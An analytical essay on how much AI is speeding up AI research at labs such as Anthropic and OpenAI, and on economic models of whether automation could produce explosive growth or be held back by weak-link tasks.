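Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier Mythos model. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that claim is true only if Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI at all but have its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, an AI safety group, thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

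OpenAI got much lower numbers by asking its researchers a question closer to this test. It asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Losing 40% of the staff would cancel out a roughly 1.7-fold gain in labor. In Greenblatt's formula, that gain produces about 32% more software progress, and the answer about computing power implies 17%. People may hesitate to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically, and these researchers work at a different company. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 12 suggests that the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

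### What agents can do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. It reports that they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Success varies widely with the type of work.

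| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the improvement since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks people give to agents. Success rates would rise even with the same model if researchers had learned which tasks agents do well, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers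 had started assigning harder tasks.

An agent with a 46% success rate can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failed task, then at 23% success the average task takes 2.8 hours, a saving of 6%. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. But if checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent takes longer than working without it, even at 46%. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, so checking time is a real concern.

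Researchers clearly find the agents worth using. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. The tenth of researchers who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. But spending can grow very fast while its benefits grow slowly, especially when the company makes the AI itself.

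An earlier OpenAI report from September 6, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had many more computers. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

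Choosing what to try may be one of those tasks. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

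OpenAI also measures results, and finds a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic does. On its internal version of the Epoch index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two cover different periods and use different versions of the index. OpenAI's agents have therefore not yet come close to doubling the pace of progress on this measure. However, most of the growth in their use came after May, and research done since then may not have reached finished models yet.

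### Benchmarks, real work and forecasts for 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In the scenario, the best AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026, and its successor triples it in January 2027. On this measure, METR's estimate looks roughly on schedule, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

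Many such forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. At an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026. Newer models score higher on capability indexes, and forecasters use those scores to estimate their horizons. One such estimate, by Todd, is 30 to 40 hours.

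Naam compared forecasts like these with data from inside AI companies and found them far too high. AI agents at Google could handle tasks of about nine minutes with an 80% success rate. The figure for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upward for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

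METR did not intend its horizon to predict performance on a company's everyday work. It measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but someone who knows the project well could be up to ten times as fast. Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam accepts the point about speed but notes that a tenfold difference is much smaller than the gaps in the data.

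The 80% standard also makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents already succeed nearly half of the time on tasks of two to four hours, and a researcher who can check results quickly gains a lot from an agent that fails half of the time. The 80% figure matters more for completely automated research, because nobody would catch mistakes and a project with many steps fails if errors accumulate.

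Even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. If real horizons doubled every four months, as METR's original chart showed for benchmarks, they would reach today's forecasts in a little over two years. Naam's more serious argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. That trend is much less certain than the gap itself, because it covers only four months, during which researchers were changing what they asked agents to do.

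METR's newest tests partly support Naam. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon and added longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

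Developers train AI on coding and mathematics using automatic checks, but there is no such check for choosing a research direction, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was good. If this difference lasts, AI will automate building and running experiments long before it can decide which ones to run. The forecasts for 2027 can be right only if AI's judgment also improves quickly, or if judgment matters less when AI can easily try a huge number of ideas.

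### Why a speed-up is not yet self-sustaining

AI can make a research team twice as fast, and the team may then stay at that pace. For the team to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each gain in AI capability must raise research effort enough to bring the next gain sooner.

Based on the rough figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that means at least 15% more effort for each point on the Epoch index, compared with about 9% so far. Leading models typically gain 14 points in a year. Over that many points, effort would grow sevenfold at 15% per point and a little more than threefold at 9%.

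Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings change at each step of the loop:

1. **More capable AI adds to research labor.** Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than it seemed before. Anthropic's labor, adjusted for quality, grew a great deal while its index rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
2. **More research labor adds to total research effort.** Here Davidson changes little. Since progress sped up without faster growth in training computing power, computing limits can't be so tight that extra labor is almost useless. They could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may only work well on ever larger computers.
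3. **More research effort makes AI more capable.** This effect also looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress probably came from advances being easier to find than before.

Davidson doesn't quantify any of these changes, so it is unclear whether one more index point now raises research effort enough to reach the threshold. The size of the revision also depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration. Davidson points out that something must have made progress faster, so people who doubt this guess should give more weight to the third step instead, unless another input, such as staff or computing power for experiments, rose sharply. Tadepalli argues that one did, and if so, the first and third steps both need less revision.

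Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". The AI Futures Project seems more confident. Davidson is more certain that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, because AI is already helping more than Davidson had thought and is improving faster. Full automation would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, since AI could do all of the research and progress could still stop accelerating if each new advance were too hard to make.

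A doubled pace is also compatible with a weak feedback loop. If the numbers of people and computers grow steadily, the pace doubles permanently when AI's share of the research (f) multiplied by the returns to research (r) reaches 0.5. Self-sustaining acceleration requires f × r to be above one. Anthropic's staff and computers were growing throughout the period that METR studied.

Benchmark results over a longer period would help to tell these cases apart. If the speed-up is a single step, Anthropic's line will stay straight at its new, steeper slope, but if progress is feeding on itself, the line will keep bending upward. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again, but a year of data on a few models is not enough to distinguish sustained acceleration from a few months of unusually fast progress.

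METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more, and because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several of them. Continued progress also would not prove the stronger claim while companies keep adding computers.

A clear test would hold computing power fixed for a long time and see whether progress still accelerates. Companies are unlikely to run one, and OpenAI gave a hint of why in August 2026. After it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used for Astra and related models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers almost immediately put most of the freed computing power to other uses, and the total across the workloads OpenAI analyzed hardly changed.

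## Could AI's feedback loops make the whole economy's growth accelerate?

AI companies kept adding computers throughout the recent acceleration. The conditions for acceleration in the earlier sections treat those computers as coming from outside the feedback loop, but companies can afford more of them partly because better AI earns money and attracts investors. If AI helps pay for its own expansion, progress could keep accelerating even when better software alone would not be enough, and the acceleration could reach the rest of the economy.

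### The loops beyond software

Chip design is one feedback loop. If AI helps engineers design better chips, the same amount of money can pay for more AI, which can then do more chip design.

Spending on AI creates another feedback loop. When AI raises output, people and firms save part of the extra income, and some of those savings pay for more chips and research. The extra AI raises output again. A growing economy also generates more data, which can make AI more capable.

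A single company can have its own spending loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, treats it as self-evident that this already happens. But AI companies still pay for most of their expansion with investors' money, so for now the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

The same paper finds little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI capability raise output across the whole economy. It cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, the extra income would pay for very little additional computing.

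### Why replacing workers creates a new loop

A richer economy can build more machines, but it doesn't produce more people. If capital receives one-third of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by about 26%. The next doubling also adds about 26% but requires twice as many new machines. Machines also wear out, and eventually replacing them uses up everything people save. Growth then continues only if technology improves.

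AI that can do people's jobs weakens this limit, because an economy can build more AI. If AI did half of the tasks that workers do now, doubling both machines and AI would raise output by about 59%. If it did all of them, output would double. The economy could then keep growing at a steady rate by reinvesting the same share of its income, even with no new ideas, and any improvement in technology would speed up growth.

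Economies probably had a loop like this in the distant past. When people lived close to subsistence, better technology fed a larger population, and a larger population had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek note that the economist Michael Kremer used such a model to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. The loop ended around 1900, when population growth stopped keeping up with income. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI workers could restore it, because an economy could again turn higher output into more workers.

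### When the loops add up to an explosion

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these loops into one model. Growth becomes explosive if

f(output) + r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware) + r(general) × f(general) ÷ labor share > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in one part of the economy, and each r is the return to research there. "Output" means producing goods and services, and "general" means all research outside software and computer hardware.

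The condition is easier to understand by following the total amount of work that AI can do, or the AI workforce. This doubles if software becomes twice as efficient, if chips do twice as much for the same money, or if companies spend twice as much on chips. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1% while the number of people stays the same:

- Software research effort rises by f(software) percent, and software eventually improves by r(software) times as much.
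- Chips improve in the same way, by r(hardware) × f(hardware) percent.
- Output rises by f(output) percent, once the economy has built the machines to go with the extra work.
- General research makes the whole economy more productive. This also leads it to build more machines, so output rises by more than the technology itself improves. Dividing by the labor share accounts for these extra machines.

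If spending on chips grows as fast as output, the AI workforce grows by the sum of these four amounts. If the sum is 1.2, an initial 1% increase leads to another of 1.2%, then 1.44%, and growth speeds up. If the sum is 0.8, each increase is smaller than the last.

Davidson and colleagues use returns of 1 for software and 5 for hardware. For general research, a return of 0.32 divided by a labor share of about 60% gives 0.53. Output has a weight of 1, so the condition becomes

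f(output) + f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general) > 1

AI can reach the threshold in several ways.

| What AI does | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% of tasks in every sector | 0.133 × 7.53 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% of software and hardware research | 0.167 × 6 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0.2 × 5 | 1.00 |
| Half of software research and 7.7% of everything else | 0.5 + 0.077 × 6.53 | 1.00 |
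| All software research | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| All production of goods and services | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| All general research | 1 × 0.53 | 0.53 |

Automating all software research would put the economy exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth, because the return to software research is one. Even a little automation elsewhere would push the combined return above one, but a slightly lower software return would bring it back below one.

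The 13% threshold looks low mainly because of hardware, which supplies 5 of the 7.53 points. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column explaining the model, that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods. Under the weights above, it has five times the effect, and the ratio is close to ten only in comparison with general research.

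Growth would also rise long before AI reached the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Small changes in automation matter much more near the threshold. With the weights above, long-run growth would be about 3.6 times its original rate at 10% automation and about nine times at 12%. An error of two percentage points in measuring automation could therefore lead a forecaster to confuse fast growth with explosive growth.

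Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have dramatic effects soon. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just above it could take many decades to approach infinite output. The threshold condition also describes what happens after the economy has had time to respond to automation. A new chip takes time to design, and its maker may have to build a factory before anyone can buy it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop because of delays like these.

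### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Output becomes infinite within six years. The sum in this case is

1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53) = 1.33

About three-quarters of the amount above one comes from automating just 5% of hardware research.

The simulation starts with fully automated software research, which no company has yet achieved, so the six years count from that point, not from today. Korinek, one of the four economists behind the model, now heads economic studies of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.

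The simulation also assumes that people always save and invest the same shares of their income. If they expected to be much richer soon, they might spend more now. Trammell and Korinek show that lower saving alone would be unlikely to prevent an explosion once machines can replace workers, because returns on investment rise so quickly that people still have a strong reason to save. It would prevent one only if people became less and less willing to postpone spending as they got richer. But it could delay an explosion considerably, which matters for a six-year forecast.

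Another assumption is that AI can make up for scarce human work fairly easily, so tasks that only people can do never hold the economy back much. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, but find that AI could still overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. This requirement is much harder to meet than reaching 13% once.

The hardware estimate is the easiest assumption to test. It comes from Moore's law, the long trend in which chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months. Trammell and Korinek explain that the number of people working on chips grew only one-fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which gives a return of 5 if chipmakers' own research produced all the gains. The return is lower if some of the gains came from progress in other industries, such as better lasers and materials.

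Dividing one growth rate by another can also give an inaccurate estimate. For the chess program Stockfish, the result was almost three times too high. If the hardware estimate were too high by the same factor, the true return would be about 1.7.

The next table lowers the hardware weight and keeps the others fixed. The lowest hardware weight, 0.32, is the return to research in the economy as a whole.

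| Hardware return | Share of all tasks AI must do | Share of software and hardware research AI must do | Sum in the simulated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 0.32 | 35% | 76% | 1.09 |

The simulated economy still explodes in every row, because full automation of software research already brings the sum to one, but it takes longer. In the formula for a single technology, the time to infinity is inversely proportional to how far the sum exceeds one. If roughly the same rule holds here, a hardware return of 1 would lengthen the time to infinity from six years to about 15.

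The result is more fragile if the software return is also lower. With the chess estimate of 0.83 for software, a hardware return of 5 gives a sum of 1.16, and growth still explodes. A hardware return of 1 gives a sum of 0.96, and growth doesn't explode. Neither value is extreme, so the model shows that an explosion is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Automating production and automating research

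Trammell and Korinek find that AI that does ordinary work is a more reliable route to fast growth than AI that does research, the main subject of the recent debate. If machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, the growth rate depends on how quickly they can copy themselves. If technology stays fixed, output grows exponentially. If it improves, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next, and growth keeps accelerating even if ideas get much harder to find.

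Land and natural resources would slow this process, but perhaps not by much. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If machines did all the work and the owners of natural resources received 5% of income, capital would receive the other 95%. Output would then grow by 20% a year if technology improved by 1% a year. With capital's current share of about one-third, the same technological progress would raise output by only 1.5% a year. The 20% figure assumes that the resource share stays at 5%. If resources became scarce enough for their share to rise a lot, growth would slow.

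Rising wages could also lead to full automation of production without a breakthrough in AI. If a machine that can do every job exists but costs more than employing people, it becomes the cheaper option once wages rise enough. Trammell and Korinek infer that an economy with rising wages would eventually adopt such machines, though this could take a very long time.

Automating research alone has a weaker effect in the standard model. With a return of about one-third, each improvement in technology allows more research, but not enough to produce an equally large improvement next time. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating all research would raise long-run growth of technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate if production still needs people. This is consistent with the 0.53 in Davidson and colleagues' condition, which is also below one.

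Even so, automated research could cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world now. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to develop machines that can do the rest of the economy's work, which would make the faster growth permanent.

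AI may also get higher returns from research than people do. A company can run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers falls as more people enter the profession. Correcting for this decline raises the estimated return from about one-third to about three-fifths, according to a 2024 study that Trammell and Korinek cite. A larger AI system might combine more ideas at once than any person can. And if research depends mainly on chips, the much higher estimate for semiconductors may be more relevant than the average for the whole economy.

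Other features of research could keep growth from exploding, no matter how many AI researchers there are. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do, and progress approaches a maximum speed. Some progress also requires experience from factories and shops, and that experience grows only as fast as the economy does.

Businesses could also lose their reason to innovate. A company pays for research because it expects to profit until a competitor develops something better. If AI let competitors catch up within weeks, fewer companies would invest. Aghion and colleagues constructed an example in which automating part of the research process slows growth. Governments could fund the research instead, so this obstacle seems easier to remove than a limit on how fast experiments can run.

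### How likely is growth of 30% a year?

In Davidson and colleagues' model, explosive growth means a rising growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu instead define it as world output at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. They ask how likely this would be if AI could do nearly all the work that people do.

One argument for acceleration is that better technology raises output on top of what extra machines and workers add. If doubling all machines and workers doubled output, even a small return to research would make growth accelerate. With the standard return of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as doubling machines and workers raises output by more than about 60%.

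They also argue that growth could be explosive without any new technology, because AI workers could be cheap. In 2023 they estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved 20% of its income could then build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, as some estimates suggest, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its income. Erdil and Besiroglu expect cheaper chips to reduce this problem. They cite computing costs halving every two and a half years, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes about eight years.

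The estimate leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate in their formula would rise from 20% to about 83%. Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper. But software alone can't build houses or care for patients, so 20% is too optimistic for the whole economy.

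Finally, automation could cause a very large one-time rise in output, even if growth later returned to normal. Erdil and Besiroglu give an example in which AI does 90% of tasks and output rises 100-fold. Growth would average 30% a year if this happened within about 17 years, but only about 12% if it took 40. This argument is the weakest, as they acknowledge, because it depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks.

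They then consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
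| Research gets harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics set a limit | Very unlikely |

Regulation is among the objections Erdil and Besiroglu take most seriously. Governments could limit large training projects or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. But Erdil and Besiroglu think countries would find it hard to keep such rules in place for decades, because AI would offer large economic and military advantages. They compare this with Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The example shows that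 it is hard to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules that limit how people use a technology at home, which are easier to enforce.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the habitable surface. If the economy needed land in proportion to its output, it could still grow more than 60-fold, enough for about 16 years of 30% growth. The speed of construction looks like a tighter limit. China, one of the fastest-growing large economies in history, grew about 15% a year at its peak and about 10% a year over longer periods. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that peak rate, but no country has sustained growth close to 30% for long.

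Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to be right, there could still be a large chance that at least one of them is. For example, if each "unlikely" objection had a 15% chance of being right, each "very unlikely" one had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only about 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that the objections are not independent. If AI were very good at solving problems, for instance, it could help overcome several obstacles at once. They consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" once AI can do nearly all work, and think a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

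Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate assumes far more automation than the threshold in Davidson and colleagues' model. If AI did 15% of tasks in every sector, growth would eventually explode in that model, but Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate would not yet apply.

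## What could stop fast AI progress from becoming fast economic growth?

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, output becomes infinite within six years, partly because AI can make up for scarce human work fairly easily. Economists who expect slower growth doubt that AI can do this so easily. They think an economy needs many kinds of work, and that the kinds AI can't do will limit total output however good AI becomes at the rest.

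### How one slow task holds back the others

Suppose an economy consists only of paperwork and nursing, and people spend half of their income on each. AI then lets the economy do far more paperwork at no extra cost, while the amount of nursing stays the same. A standard formula gives total output:

output = (½ × paperwork^a + ½ × nursing^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ equals one, output is the square root of the product of paperwork and nursing. The table starts with one unit of each.

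| Amount of paperwork | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between paperwork and nursing is 0.5, more paperwork can never more than double output, because patients still need nurses. Once there is 100 times as much paperwork, it is so cheap that its share of spending has fallen from 50% to 1%, so further price cuts save people almost nothing. If the elasticity is 2, people use paperwork in place of nursing wherever they can, and the same increase raises its share of spending to 91%.

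Economists call tasks like nursing weak links. Computing, by contrast, is a task that has become cheap. Jones finds that computers have accounted for only about 3 to 4.5% of US income since the mid-1980s, even though businesses now use them everywhere, because their prices fell so quickly.

The table leaves out the possibility that workers change jobs. If half of the workers did paperwork and could all become nurses as good as the existing ones, the amount of nursing would double. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then level off at four times its original level instead of twice. The size of the gain therefore depends on how easily people can change jobs.

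### Weak links in past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this idea to explain American growth since 1950. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.3. They estimate that in private businesses, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital) would have disappeared.

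To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks each industry needs and estimate how much of each task machines did in each year. They call this measurement heroic, and their results depend on it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The 87% figure falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1.

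If Jones and Tonetti are right, growth comes mainly from machines taking over new tasks, and much less from machines getting better at the tasks they already do. AI that becomes superhuman at coding would matter less for the economy than AI that becomes adequate at many other jobs. They illustrate this with extreme cases in which AI can do unlimited amounts of some kinds of work and nothing else changes.

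| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by only about 19%. But the range in the last column is very wide, and economists disagree about the elasticity. The calculation also assumes that people who used to do cognitive work stay idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and were equally good at them, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50% at an elasticity of 0.3.

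### Slow growth for decades, or an explosion by 2060

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up both production and research. If automation continues at the pace of US businesses in general, growth per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, provided machines can eventually do everything. But if people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

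These are simulations of a preliminary model, and the numbers are still changing. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise the 2040 growth rate in the fast case to 13%. That case also starts with growth of more than 4% in 2020, about twice the long-run US rate. Its dates make more sense as a delay of about 40 years between the time the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry and an explosion in growth.

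In this model, weak links therefore delay an explosion but don't rule it out. Even in the slow case, the feedback between automation and research is only slightly too weak to make growth explode, and growth approaches 19% a year after many generations. For the first 75 years, the slow case looks the same whether or not machines will eventually do all of the work, so decades of ordinary growth statistics could not show whether they will.

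### Acemoglu's low forecast

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in 2024, reaches a low estimate with a simpler calculation. In Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years, and that businesses would gain about 14% on average from using it. Multiplying less rounded versions of these numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. MIT Sloan reported that he expected GDP to rise by about 1%.

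The forecast has hardly changed since. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave Acemoglu's figures as a 0.55% productivity gain and a 1 to 1.5% increase in GDP. In an essay that autumn, Acemoglu explained the 5% of tasks figure. According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to do simple office and cognitive work, about 20% of all work, by the end of the 2020s. Firms would automate a quarter of that within ten years, based on how quickly electricity and computers spread. Acemoglu admits that models have improved faster than expected but says few ready-made applications have changed how firms produce things. Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'* quotes Acemoglu calling the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

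Each input could easily be too low. If firms automated all of the 20% within ten years, the gain would be 2.8%, and if AI also cut costs by half instead of 14%, it would be 10%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the same formula in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel found a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. But even a 10% gain over a decade adds only about one percentage point to annual growth, so generous inputs alone don't produce a forecast of explosive growth.

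Acemoglu says the gains could be much larger if AI let people do things they couldn't do before, or if it came close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu doubts such AI is near. So Acemoglu's number is a forecast that AI will remain limited for a decade, not evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

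### Doubling a fifth of the economy

Ian Goldin, an economist at Oxford, makes a similar but simpler argument in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and British economies. If AI doubled productivity in all three, total output would rise by only 20%. Goldin expects AI to have little effect on productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services.

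A large gain in a few industries can be a modest one for the whole economy. Spread over ten years, a 20% gain in national output adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, which then returns to normal. Even 20% may be too high, because people don't necessarily want twice as many contracts and bank services. If the elasticity of substitution between these industries' output and everything else is 0.5, doubling their output raises total output by only 11%, and increasing it without limit raises the total by at most 25%.

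But the calculation leaves out research. New materials, drugs and machines can raise productivity in construction and care too, and researchers can keep inventing more of them. If AI-assisted research raised productivity growth throughout the economy from 1% to 2% a year, the extra output would pass Goldin's 20% after about 19 years and keep growing.

How much AI can speed up research outside software is uncertain, because research has weak links of its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives the example of designing a cancer drug. Scientists have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that acts on it, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI has become excellent at predicting protein structures, but the tests take as long as before.

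Benjamin Jones shows that a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of the research budget. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on AI and other machines, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. As machines get better at the same tasks, their share of the budget shrinks, so the next improvement speeds up progress by less. Their share rises when they take over additional tasks.

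Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) models the US economy until 2030. In the model, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1%, even if AI advances very quickly. They consider this a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Leaving out research therefore makes little difference to a forecast for 2030, but it could make Goldin's figure badly wrong for 2050.

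### When AI is much better at some work than at other work

AI only needs to be good at AI research to speed up its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this narrow capability and contrasts it with the broad capability that most of the economy needs. If better algorithms make AI much better at finding still better algorithms, but hardly any better at running a hospital ward or renovating a house, AI research can accelerate while economic output barely changes.

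There is good reason to expect such a gap, because most work lacks the automatic checks that make code and mathematics easy to train on. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that most studies of AI and productivity share a bias toward easy, well-defined tasks that are not typical of the economy. According to Fortune (2026), he also sees little sign of wide adoption beyond coding, and points out that employment in customer service and manufacturing has barely changed. Employment is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a company can use AI heavily and keep its staff.

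Small error rates can also keep AI from saving much time. Acemoglu has dictated text with speech-recognition software since 1997. A recent version advertised 99% accuracy, but the remaining 1% can change what a sentence means, so Acemoglu still has to reread every email. Going from 99% to nearly 100% would save more time than many earlier improvements did, because it would remove the rereading.

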